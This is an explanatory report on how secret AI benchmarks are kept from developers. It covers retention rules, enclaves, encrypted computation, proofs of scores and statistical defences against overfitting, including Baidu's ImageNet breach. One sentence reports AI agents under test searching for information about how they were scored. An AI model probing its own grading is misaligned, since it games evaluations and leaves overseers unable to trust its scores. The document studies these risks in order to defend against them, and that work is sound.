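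In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had performed on par with models about two months old. Part of CAISI's evidence came from PortBench, a secret test CAISI built, in which models translate command-line programs into other programming languages. DeepSeek's model scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

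CAISI's main safeguard was to commit to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so that it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also described its method and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test, which makes a faulty setup less likely. But CAISI did not point to a list of benchmarks published in advance, so readers have to trust that it made the commitment. Even a published list would not prevent CAISI from building a test that happened to suit American models.

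The ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private tasks are better evidence of whether CAISI tilted PortBench against DeepSeek, because CAISI did not write them. On the ARC-AGI-2 version, GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Opus 4.6 scored 63%, and DeepSeek V4 scored 46%. The models ranked in the same order on PortBench, which makes it less likely that CAISI tilted it.

Since then, CAISI's bigger problem has been whether it can publish at all. Hsiao wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

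In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre, now renamed, to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

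Written rules make it easier for civil servants to resist such pressure, but the Commerce Department has weakened its own. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August the department removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a dispute about census research and had no direct connection with AI, but it matters to anyone considering giving secret test data to NIST, which is part of the department. A month before the change, NIST had introduced its AITE programme, which relies on such data.

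### OpenAI's FrontierScience

OpenAI built FrontierScience from more than 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It published 160 of them and held out the rest to detect contamination of the published questions (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar hidden ones, it may have seen the public ones in training.

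OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it chose the questions, ran the tests and used its own GPT-5 model to grade the longer answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest on the 100 olympiad-style questions, with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error is about eight points, so this lead means very little. GPT-5.2 also tied with GPT-5 for first place on the 60 research questions, at 25%.

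OpenAI offered several safeguards. Outside scientists and olympiad medallists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work, and anyone can examine the 160 published ones. OpenAI also discarded or changed questions that its internal models answered well. It expects that this made the test somewhat harder for its own models than for others, and it probably did, at least for models similar to the ones used as a filter. However, GPT-5 grades the answers, which could favour OpenAI's models if it gives higher marks to answers written in a familiar style. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the judgments of models and people using the same marking scheme, which makes a large effect less likely.

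The hidden questions guard against contamination better in other developers' models than in OpenAI's. Google cannot train on questions it has never received, but OpenAI has all of them. When OpenAI tests its own model, the questions count as held out only if the people who train the model cannot access them. Outsiders cannot verify this or compare public and hidden scores themselves, so they depend on OpenAI to report contamination in its own models.

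CAISI nevertheless used the published FrontierScience questions in its DeepSeek evaluation. DeepSeek V4 scored 74%, two points above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and five below GPT-5.5.

### Does independence require independent funding?

Funding from outside the AI industry is not enough to make a custodian independent. CAISI runs on public money, yet the administration was reportedly able to halt its reports. The ARC Prize Foundation was still covering its own costs in December 2024 when, by its own account, it tested o3 with OpenAI and its president joined OpenAI's livestream to announce the model. A custodian without industry funding may still want early access to new models and the publicity of a famous company's launch.

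It is harder to settle whether a custodian needs independent funding. The foundation takes money from AI developers but denies them access to its questions, which suggests that a custodian can keep funding separate from access. But outsiders cannot confirm that the foundation does so, and it offers donors advisory roles, which can give them influence over the next test even if they have no access to the current one.

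Access to the questions has the most direct effect on a score. A developer that has them can benefit even if the custodian is completely honest, and the custodian cannot undo the disclosure. Funding affects scores more slowly. A donor that dislikes its results can stop giving, and a custodian that fears this may make its next test easier. Readers who know the donors can allow for that pressure, but they usually cannot tell who has seen a question.

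Ownership of the questions matters most when the custodian and the developer are in dispute. If xAI stopped donating to the ARC Prize Foundation, the foundation would keep its questions and could go on testing xAI's models. Epoch AI is in a weaker position with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns. Even a custodian that owns every question may not be independent if a developer owns much of the custodian, as in the Scale AI case.

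A custodian that takes developers' money but keeps the questions to itself can therefore be a better judge than a developer that pays for its own test and has all the answers. An arrangement in which companies paid but could not choose or punish their examiner would be better still. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes this for safety audits. AI companies that joined would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

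The proposal covers auditors but leaves open who would own any secret questions they used. It would also put a federal body in charge, and the federation itself warns that partisan influence over federal agencies is growing. The clearinghouse might free auditors from commercial pressure but expose them to the kind of political pressure CAISI has faced.

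## Testing a company's model without giving it the questions

A closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so even a custodian that owns its questions has to send them to the developer to test the model. Custodians have mostly relied on contracts to stop developers from keeping what they receive. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the terms for its newest model, and one custodian decided it could no longer run its test.

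### The path of one question

A puzzle from the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate an unstated rule, and one more grid to which the model must apply it. When the ARC Prize Foundation tests a closed model, copies of the puzzle can remain at several points:

1. The custodian's computer. The foundation's testing program reads the puzzle from a private file and sends it with a request for an answer. The solution stays behind. Copies may exist in backups and with the people who wrote or checked the puzzle.
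2. A cloud company. Custodians usually reach a model through its API, a channel that lets one program send prompts to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to some developers' models, and a custodian that goes through them has a second company's storage to worry about.
3. The developer's server. Encryption protects the puzzle on the way, but the server must decrypt it before the model can read it. The server may then write the prompt to a log, or keep a processed version in a cache so that the model can reuse it cheaply.
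4. Safety monitoring. Automatic classifiers may check the prompt for signs of misuse. The developer may store prompts for a time to look for patterns across many requests, and may keep a suspicious one for longer.
5. The model's tools. If the model can search the web, it may put part of the puzzle into a query, which then reaches a search engine.
6. The developer's record of the answer. The server sends the model's answer back to the custodian, but the developer may also keep it alongside the prompt.
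7. Grading. The custodian's verifier compares the answer with the solution. This can happen entirely on the custodian's computer, so the solution never has to leave it.

A strong model's stored answers will include most of the solutions, even though the custodian never sends them. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A full log of such a run would contain the questions and correct answers to nearly all of them. The developer wouldn't know which answers were wrong, but so few errors would hardly matter if it wanted to train on the log.

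The custodian also has to keep the solutions away from the model, because a model with tools may be able to reach other computers. In July 2026, AI agents being tested looked for information about how they were scored.

### Running the solver offline

In the fully private route, the custodian keeps the questions and the entrant sends in its program. Entrants in the annual ARC Prize competition submit their code to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle runs the code on the private evaluation set without an internet connection and returns a score.

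Entrants have to include the model itself in their submission, so they need one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) they can copy. For its ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize supplied a template built on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

The ARC Prize Foundation calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage". One reason for the qualification is that Kaggle, which receives the questions only as a host, belongs to Google, a model developer. The foundation therefore has to trust Google to keep its contest business separate from the teams that build its models. There is no sign that Google has failed to do so.

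The main drawback of offline testing is that it excludes closed models, because their developers will not upload the weights to a contest website. For a while, this meant that the best-protected questions were used to test relatively weak systems. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the 2026 results, which were released on 4 December. That is less than five points below GPT-6.2's score on the semi-private set. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the contestants built their programs for these particular puzzles, but the 2026 score shows that a system running offline can now do very well on them.

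A test run on Kaggle is not necessarily fully private. The ARC Prize Foundation also uses Kaggle to verify outside researchers' open-source systems on semi-private tasks, and it allows those systems internet access. Most competitive systems need more computing power than Kaggle provides, so they send the work to rented machines at companies such as Modal or Lambda.

The foundation's staff first audit the code to make sure it does not log sensitive information or contact unknown services. They then open the researcher's notebook, replace the public tasks with secret ones and start the run, which must finish within 12 hours. They use the foundation's own accounts with the computing companies, so the researcher does not control the machines that receive the tasks. The foundation rarely verifies a system that has to send data to an untrusted service.

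A code audit can catch a program that openly copies the questions to a website, but it is less reliable at finding a few hidden lines in a large program or in one of the software packages it loads. The foundation also requires the full solution to be open source, which gives others a chance to find what the auditors missed, though perhaps only after the questions have leaked.

### Contracts and precautions for closed models

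For closed models, the custodian cannot audit the code or choose the machine it runs on. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider it tests. A provider that keeps its promise has no log of the questions that it could train on or that a hacker or curious employee could later find.

The custodian cannot check that the provider has deleted anything. It would probably learn of a violation only from a whistleblower, a security breach or a suspicious jump in scores. The agreement also lets the provider read the question while processing it, because the model could not answer otherwise.

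Confidentiality agreements cover what people do with the questions. For example, an engineer who sees a puzzle while investigating a failed request is not allowed to pass it on. The foundation signs these agreements "where applicable" and works with providers to avoid accidental storage. It also says it builds personal relationships with researchers and executives at the labs, which may help but which outsiders cannot check.

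Turning off web search is simpler, and the custodian does it itself. The foundation leaves search off when it tests closed models because a query could leak semi-private tasks to the web. It also disables other tools by default, including code execution, and promises to declare any exceptions.

The foundation prefers large commercial providers both to discourage overfitting and to limit how many companies see the questions, which it gives as one reason for not testing every model. A large company has more to lose if customers learn that it has broken a contract, but it also has more employees, more complicated logging systems and more to gain from a record score.

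Even with these restrictions, the questions go to many companies. ARC Prize's results for 9 June to 20 November 2026 include 38 entries from 14 companies. The foundation often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, so the same question may go to the same company several times. If, for illustration, each of the 14 companies independently had a 99% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them kept it would be 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. The risk that at least one company breaks its promise grows with each company added.

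If a developer has published a model's weights, a custodian can avoid some of this exposure by running the model on its own computers, without sending the questions to anyone. The foundation instead uses the developer's API or, if there isn't one, another company that hosts the model. This saves a small nonprofit from having to rent and run large machines, but gives up the main security advantage of open weights.

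The foundation's other main defence is to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, so that the scores people care about most come from questions that have been exposed less.

### Epoch AI's runs on chat websites

Epoch AI has been less strict about web search. *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on 48 research-level problems, and the models could search the web and run code. None of the three had an API at the time, so Epoch AI used the companies' chat websites and graded the answers by hand.

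Epoch AI considered search legitimate because the problems were not public and a mathematician may look up papers. This is a good answer to the concern that a model might find the solution online, but it does not address the concern that the model might disclose part of the problem in its queries. A query that combines several unusual terms from a problem could reveal the problem's subject, and perhaps its key idea, to the search company.

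The two custodians have different reasons to allow or forbid search. An ARC puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so searching the web would add risk and almost no benefit. Research mathematics depends on earlier results, so a test without access to the literature would be a worse measure of how well a model could help a mathematician. A safer compromise would be an offline library of papers, because the model's queries would stay on the custodian's computers. But on a chat website, the custodian cannot replace the company's search tool with its own.

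The runs sent all 48 problems to OpenAI, Google and xAI, including the 20 that Epoch AI was withholding from OpenAI. GPT-5 Pro became available through an API soon afterwards, and Epoch AI tested it again with its usual harness, so OpenAI's servers received the problems a second time. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total.

A chat website also stores the questions in another place, since such sites normally save users' conversations. Epoch AI's announcement gave no retention terms for the runs, so readers cannot tell how long the companies kept the problems. Any answers the companies stored would have revealed few correct solutions at the time, because the best model solved only 13% of the problems in a single run.

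### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Paying customers had been able to opt out of retention with earlier Claude models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The new rule also applied when customers used the model through another company's cloud, and it overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out. A custodian with a zero-retention agreement therefore could not rely on it for the model that most needed testing.

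Anthropic's reason was that it could not detect some kinds of misuse by looking at one request at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker may spread a job over many sessions and accounts. Each request may look harmless, and the company can see the pattern only by comparing the request with earlier ones. Detecting the use of stolen login details also requires this comparison, because it shows up as a departure from the customer's normal behaviour.

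Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data and to delete it after 30 days. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, make exceptions for safety investigations and legal obligations. Forrester noted that Anthropic would log any access by its employees.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on these terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their secret prompts.

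The refusal can look excessive because the foundation had already sent its semi-private tasks to many companies and had only their word that they deleted them. Anthropic was now asking it to accept a different promise, to keep the tasks briefly and not misuse them. A company willing to break that promise might well have broken a promise to delete the tasks.

But the two promises carry different risks even if the company is honest. A hacker, an employee or a court can obtain a stored file, and an engineer can copy it into the wrong dataset by mistake, but none of this can happen once the file is deleted. Waiving zero retention for Anthropic would also have made it hard for the foundation to require it of other developers. The foundation's newest questions were particularly worth protecting, since even a month later the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 8%.

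The refusal left readers without a verified ARC score for one of the most capable models available. The foundation could not offer a fully private test instead, because that would have required Anthropic to hand over the model.

Epoch AI did test Fable 5. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on the corrected version of Tier 4, using Epoch AI's standard harness. The terms of the test are not public. If Anthropic's default terms applied, the company held most of FrontierMath's questions for 30 days, along with correct answers to nearly nine in ten of them. OpenAI already had many of those problems permanently, so Epoch AI had less secrecy to lose than the ARC Prize Foundation did.

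### The new arrangement and the missing scores

Anthropic took Fable 5 out of circulation for a time after its release. On 24 July it launched Claude Opus 5, and The Batch's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the model's features. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified results dated the day of the launch, including 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the ARC Prize Foundation had objected to the retention rule, not to testing Anthropic's models in general.

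Business customers also disliked the rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the storage company Box, who expected Anthropic to change the policy once it hurt revenue. Anthropic says it developed a replacement with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

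Under the new arrangement, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers could use both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with zero data retention.

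This is better for a custodian than the original rule, because the stored copy of a question would stay in an account the custodian controls. The test is still not fully private, because Anthropic's server has to read the question to answer it and its monitoring software reads the question again later. The custodian has to trust that neither keeps a copy.

Verified scores did follow. ARC Prize's results now include all three generations of Fable:

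| Model | Release date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 97.5% | 90.0% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The list does not label its scores as verified or semi-private, but its figures for Opus 5 match the ones ARC Prize labels that way elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation also counts only scores from its hidden tasks as verified. The Fable scores are therefore very probably the same kind.

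It is less clear when the foundation tested Fable 5 and on what terms. The dates in the list appear to be release dates, since the foundation declined to test Fable 5 when it came out. It most likely ran the test after Anthropic offered temporary zero retention in September. But that offer was for customers' "own internal business applications", which is an odd description of a public benchmark. Anthropic may have interpreted the phrase generously or made a separate agreement with the foundation.

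Many other models also lack ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the absence of scores for Fable 5 and 5.1 does not show that the dispute continued. In July, ARC Prize had put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on that test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That figure never appeared among the Fable results, so it may have come from the public games, which the foundation can send to anyone under any terms.

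Readers had to wait for Fable 5's ARC-AGI-2 score, but it did not show a dramatic advance. At 89.2%, it was slightly below the 92.5% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out a month later.

The temporary arrangement gives custodians little long-term security because Anthropic can change or withdraw it, and 30-day retention remains the default for all the Fable models. Other developers may adopt policies like Anthropic's new one. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Monitoring and secrecy are likely to conflict most in tests of dangerous abilities. A monitoring system should flag a question about making a pathogen, and Anthropic can keep prompts for longer than 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation.

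### Which model gave the answer?

Fable 5 also made it harder to know which model had answered a question. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the API, the evaluator received a refusal and could retry the question on Opus 4.8.

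These choices greatly affected some scores. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On a broad index of tasks from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, Opus 4.8 supplied about 8% of the answers.

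Both ways of scoring can be useful. Someone choosing a product wants to know how the whole service performs, including the older model behind it, while someone studying Fable 5 itself needs a score without the substitutions. Evaluators can separate the two scores only if they know when a substitution happened. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they had to search a separate log to find out.

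Anthropic also built in a safeguard that gave no notice. According to iTnews, it made Fable 5 less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing model. An evaluator whose questions triggered it would have recorded a low score without knowing why.

Zero data retention does not address this problem. A custodian that sends questions to a developer's server has to trust the developer about what happens to the questions and which model answers them.

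### Three technical substitutes

Computer scientists have developed methods that could replace some of this trust. They differ in what they hide and from whom:

| Method | Can the developer read the questions? | Can the custodian copy the model? | Does it show which model answered? | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's server with zero data retention | Yes | No | No | The developer's promise |
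| Offline run on the custodian's side | No | Yes | Yes | The custodian and its host |
| Secure hardware | No | No | Yes | The chip's maker and the agreed program |
| Joint computation on encrypted inputs | No | No | Not by itself | That both sides follow the protocol |
| Cryptographic proof of the score | Yes | No | Yes | The cryptography and how the prover set it up |

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. The custodian and the developer can use one as a neutral room in which the model takes the test:

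1. They agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, grade the answers and output only the score. Each side inspects the code and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave, computes the same fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
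3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they are correct, the developer sends the model's weights and the custodian sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the signed score and erases everything else.

The program can also compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the result. If the developer later releases a model with different weights, the fingerprints will not match.

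Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and tested it on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Their design also lets users check that the service they are using runs the model that passed the audit. If a developer offered this check for a model like Fable 5, users could tell when a different model was responding.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built TRUCE, a system for testing models on private benchmarks with either secure hardware or the encrypted computation described below. They found that secure hardware added negligible overhead. This is plausible because the processor does the same calculations as usual, and the only extra work is encrypting data that enters or leaves the protected area.

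Size is a greater obstacle than speed. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single large AI chip. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about 2,000 gigabytes. It would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory for the calculations. All those chips and the connections between them would have to be protected.

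The parties also have to trust the chip. Its manufacturer could make a mistake or keep a copy of the signing key, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. Physical attacks are a particular concern here because the developer has the most to gain from reading the questions, and it would probably want the machine in its own data centre so that its weights stay there. A neutral data centre would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to send its weights, its most valuable file, off-site.

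The agreed program needs to be checked as carefully as the chip. If it prints the questions in an error message, the attestation will still pass, because the agreed program did run.

### Joint computation on encrypted inputs

Secure multi-party computation does not need a trusted chip. The two sides split their data into random-looking pieces and calculate with them, so neither sees the other's input.

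Suppose that all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and the custodian wants to hide the number 7. It picks a random number, 40, and gives it to the developer. It keeps 67, because 40 + 67 = 107, which wraps around to 7. The 40 reveals nothing to the developer, since it could belong to any secret number from 0 to 99. The developer splits its number, 3, into 58 and 45 in the same way and gives the 45 to the custodian. To add the secret numbers, each side adds the two pieces it holds. The developer gets 40 + 58 = 98, and the custodian gets 67 + 45 = 112, which wraps around to 12. Together these make 110, which wraps around to 10, the sum of 7 and 3.

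Multiplication takes more work, because each side needs information about the other's pieces. Let x be a number from the question and w a weight from the model. Before the test, the two sides receive pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab. They then reveal the differences d = x − a and e = w − b. These look random because nobody knows a or b. The product they want is

xw = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + ab.

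Each side can calculate its piece of every term on the right without learning x or w. A language model is mostly multiplications and additions like these, so the two sides can run the whole model this way. At the end, they reveal only the answer or the score.

The difficulty is the number of operations. The two sides must exchange data at every layer of the model, and steps other than addition and multiplication, such as finding the largest of several numbers, require further rounds of messages. A language model also runs through all its layers again for every token, or piece of a word, it writes.

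Rajore and colleagues describe the overhead of the cryptographic version of TRUCE as tractable, but it is far higher than that of secure hardware. To give an idea of the scale, the system in *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would need nearly five weeks for one question. Newer methods are faster, but today's leading models are much larger than LLaMA-7B. Multiple-choice tests are more realistic, since the model may have to produce only one token.

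Because the method hides the developer's weights, the custodian cannot tell which model they belong to, and a developer could enter a special version tuned for the test. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of its model in advance and prove that it had used the same weights, which would require more computation.

### Proof that a score came from a given model

A zkSNARK is a short cryptographic proof that someone did a calculation correctly, and it does not reveal the secret numbers used in the calculation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to benchmarks.

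The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. It then runs the model on the test and produces a proof that it knows a set of weights with this fingerprint and that a model with these weights gets, say, 83% of the questions right. Anyone can check the proof in far less time than it would take to run the test, and the weights remain secret. A developer that had used another model for some of the questions could not produce a valid proof.

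To make the proof, the developer must first translate the whole model into a long list of equations over whole numbers. This requires rounding the weights, which can slightly change the model's answers. Creating the proof also takes far more computing than running the model. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a range of real models, but all were much smaller than the language models at the top of current leaderboards.

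For secret tests, the more basic limitation is that the developer needs the questions to make the proof. South and colleagues designed their system for public test questions and private weights. It protects readers from a false score but does not hide the custodian's questions from the developer.

A custodian could still use such a proof when it retires a set of questions. It would publish the questions, since leaking them would no longer matter, and ask the developer to prove that the model with the original fingerprint achieved its earlier score. But the developer would have to publish the fingerprint before the first test and keep a copy of the old model to run again.

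## What repeated scoring reveals about a hidden test

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing the questions. Each score depends partly on which questions the custodian included, so a developer that always keeps whichever version of its model scores highest gradually fits the model to those questions.

### The best of 20 equal models

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 35% on the kind of question in the test. The custodian scores all 20 on 48 questions, the number of private problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Each score has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 48), or about 6.9 percentage points, so luck alone will put some versions above 40% and others below 30%.

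The developer announces only the highest score. Among 20 independent scores that follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. Here that is 13 points, so the developer can expect to announce about 48% for a model that solves 35% of new questions, even though nobody leaked a question and the custodian graded every answer correctly.

Larger tests reduce the problem but do not remove it:

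| Questions | A test of this size | Standard error | Average excess of the best of 20 | The same, if the scores have a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.9 points | 13 points | 5.7 points |
| 120 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 4.4 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 290 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2.8 points | 5.2 points | 2.3 points |

The last column is usually closer to reality, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same questions. If all 20 solved the same ones, their scores would be identical and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. A correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies the excess by √(1−ρ). The 48 questions may also suit all the versions by chance, but the ordinary margin of error already covers that.

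Trying more versions inflates the best score only slowly. On 48 questions with independent scores, the best of 100 versions scores about 17 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 22. Real versions also differ in ability, so the top scorer is often better as well as lucky. Its score is still too high on average, and the simplest correction is to test that version once more on fresh questions.

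### When each attempt depends on the last score

The 20 versions in this example existed before the custodian scored any of them. In practice, a developer looks at a score, changes the model and asks for another score. This adaptive reuse of the test can do much more damage.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* how many questions a custodian needs to keep k scores accurate. If the developer fixes all k submissions in advance, the number of questions needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. If each submission can depend on earlier scores and the custodian reports plain averages, the number may have to grow in proportion to k. On a test with n questions, the possible error is then roughly √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but √(log k / n) by only 1.4.

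Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows where the extra error comes from. It works on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists would produce a score of about 57% on a 4,000-question test. The person submitting them would know nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on any other questions.

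The attack works only on questions with few possible answers. A developer could submit random 20-digit answers to FrontierMath for years and learn nothing. For tests like that, the realistic danger is that a developer will use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

Reusing a hidden test can inflate scores even when nobody intends an attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary analyst who follows a common routine on pure noise. There are 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. The analyst keeps the attributes that seem to predict the label in both sets, combines the 500 strongest and measures an accuracy of over 63% on the held-out records, although no method can do better than 50% on new records. The score is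 inflated because the analyst used the held-out data both to choose the attributes and to judge them.

Custodians can limit such errors by giving out less information. If they add a suitable amount of random noise to each score, the number of questions has to grow only with the square root of k. Another method in the 2015 paper, Thresholdout, compares the analyst's results on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with noise added. It stops answering after a set number of these corrections. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out records.

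### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards. The organiser first chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the score privately.
2. Compare it with the best score published so far for that contestant.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it.
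4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If a contestant's published score is 40%, submitting a model that scores 40.6% leaves it at 40%, but submitting one that scores 41.3% raises it to 41%.

With a margin of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the contestant submits. All other submissions get the same uninformative reply. The attack's random lists would also stop being useful, because each improvement makes another random list less likely to beat the record.

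Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant uses. They also proved that no scoring rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee is useful only for large tests. With 120 questions and 100 submissions, its bound is about 34 points, even ignoring the constant factor. The actual error would normally be far smaller, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

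Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by checking whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, its error stayed small while ordinary scores became badly inflated. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

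The Ladder is weaker if one contestant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that compares submissions with the whole leaderboard, but most organisers forbid multiple accounts instead.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

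A team at the Chinese company Baidu broke the submission limit in ImageNet's image-recognition contest. The organisers kept the test answers on their own server and allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet's statement (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day period.

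The organisers explained that the team could gain by picking the best of many nearly identical systems, an advantage they called "small but potentially significant", and by using the test to decide which methods to develop further. The second advantage lasts longer, and the organisers were concerned about any new Baidu entry that built on these results. They declared the existing results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu's team not to take part for 12 months.

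Baidu apologised. Its own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed the lead author of the paper that reported the results, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*. The organisers could discover the breach only because every submission went through their server.

### Why Kaggle contests show little overfitting

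If adaptive reuse were as harmful in practice as in the worst case, most machine-learning contests would have misleading leaderboards. Kaggle contests are a good way to check this because Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. It shows contestants their scores on one part during the contest and uses the other to choose the winner. A system that has overfitted to the visible scores should do worse on the second part.

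Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such comparisons often revealed significant overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of it. Even among the best entries, the accuracy gap was typically less than one percentage point. Most contests with large gaps had very small test sets or had not divided the questions at random.

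This is strong evidence that ordinary machine-learning work does not resemble the attack. Contestants try sensible methods, and a method that works on one half of the test usually works on the other. Similar systems also make similar mistakes, which reduces the gain from choosing among them.

Roelofs and colleagues even questioned whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. Kaggle restricts how often contestants may submit, so their data cannot settle this. Overfitting was rare in the contests, but it might not have been without those restrictions.

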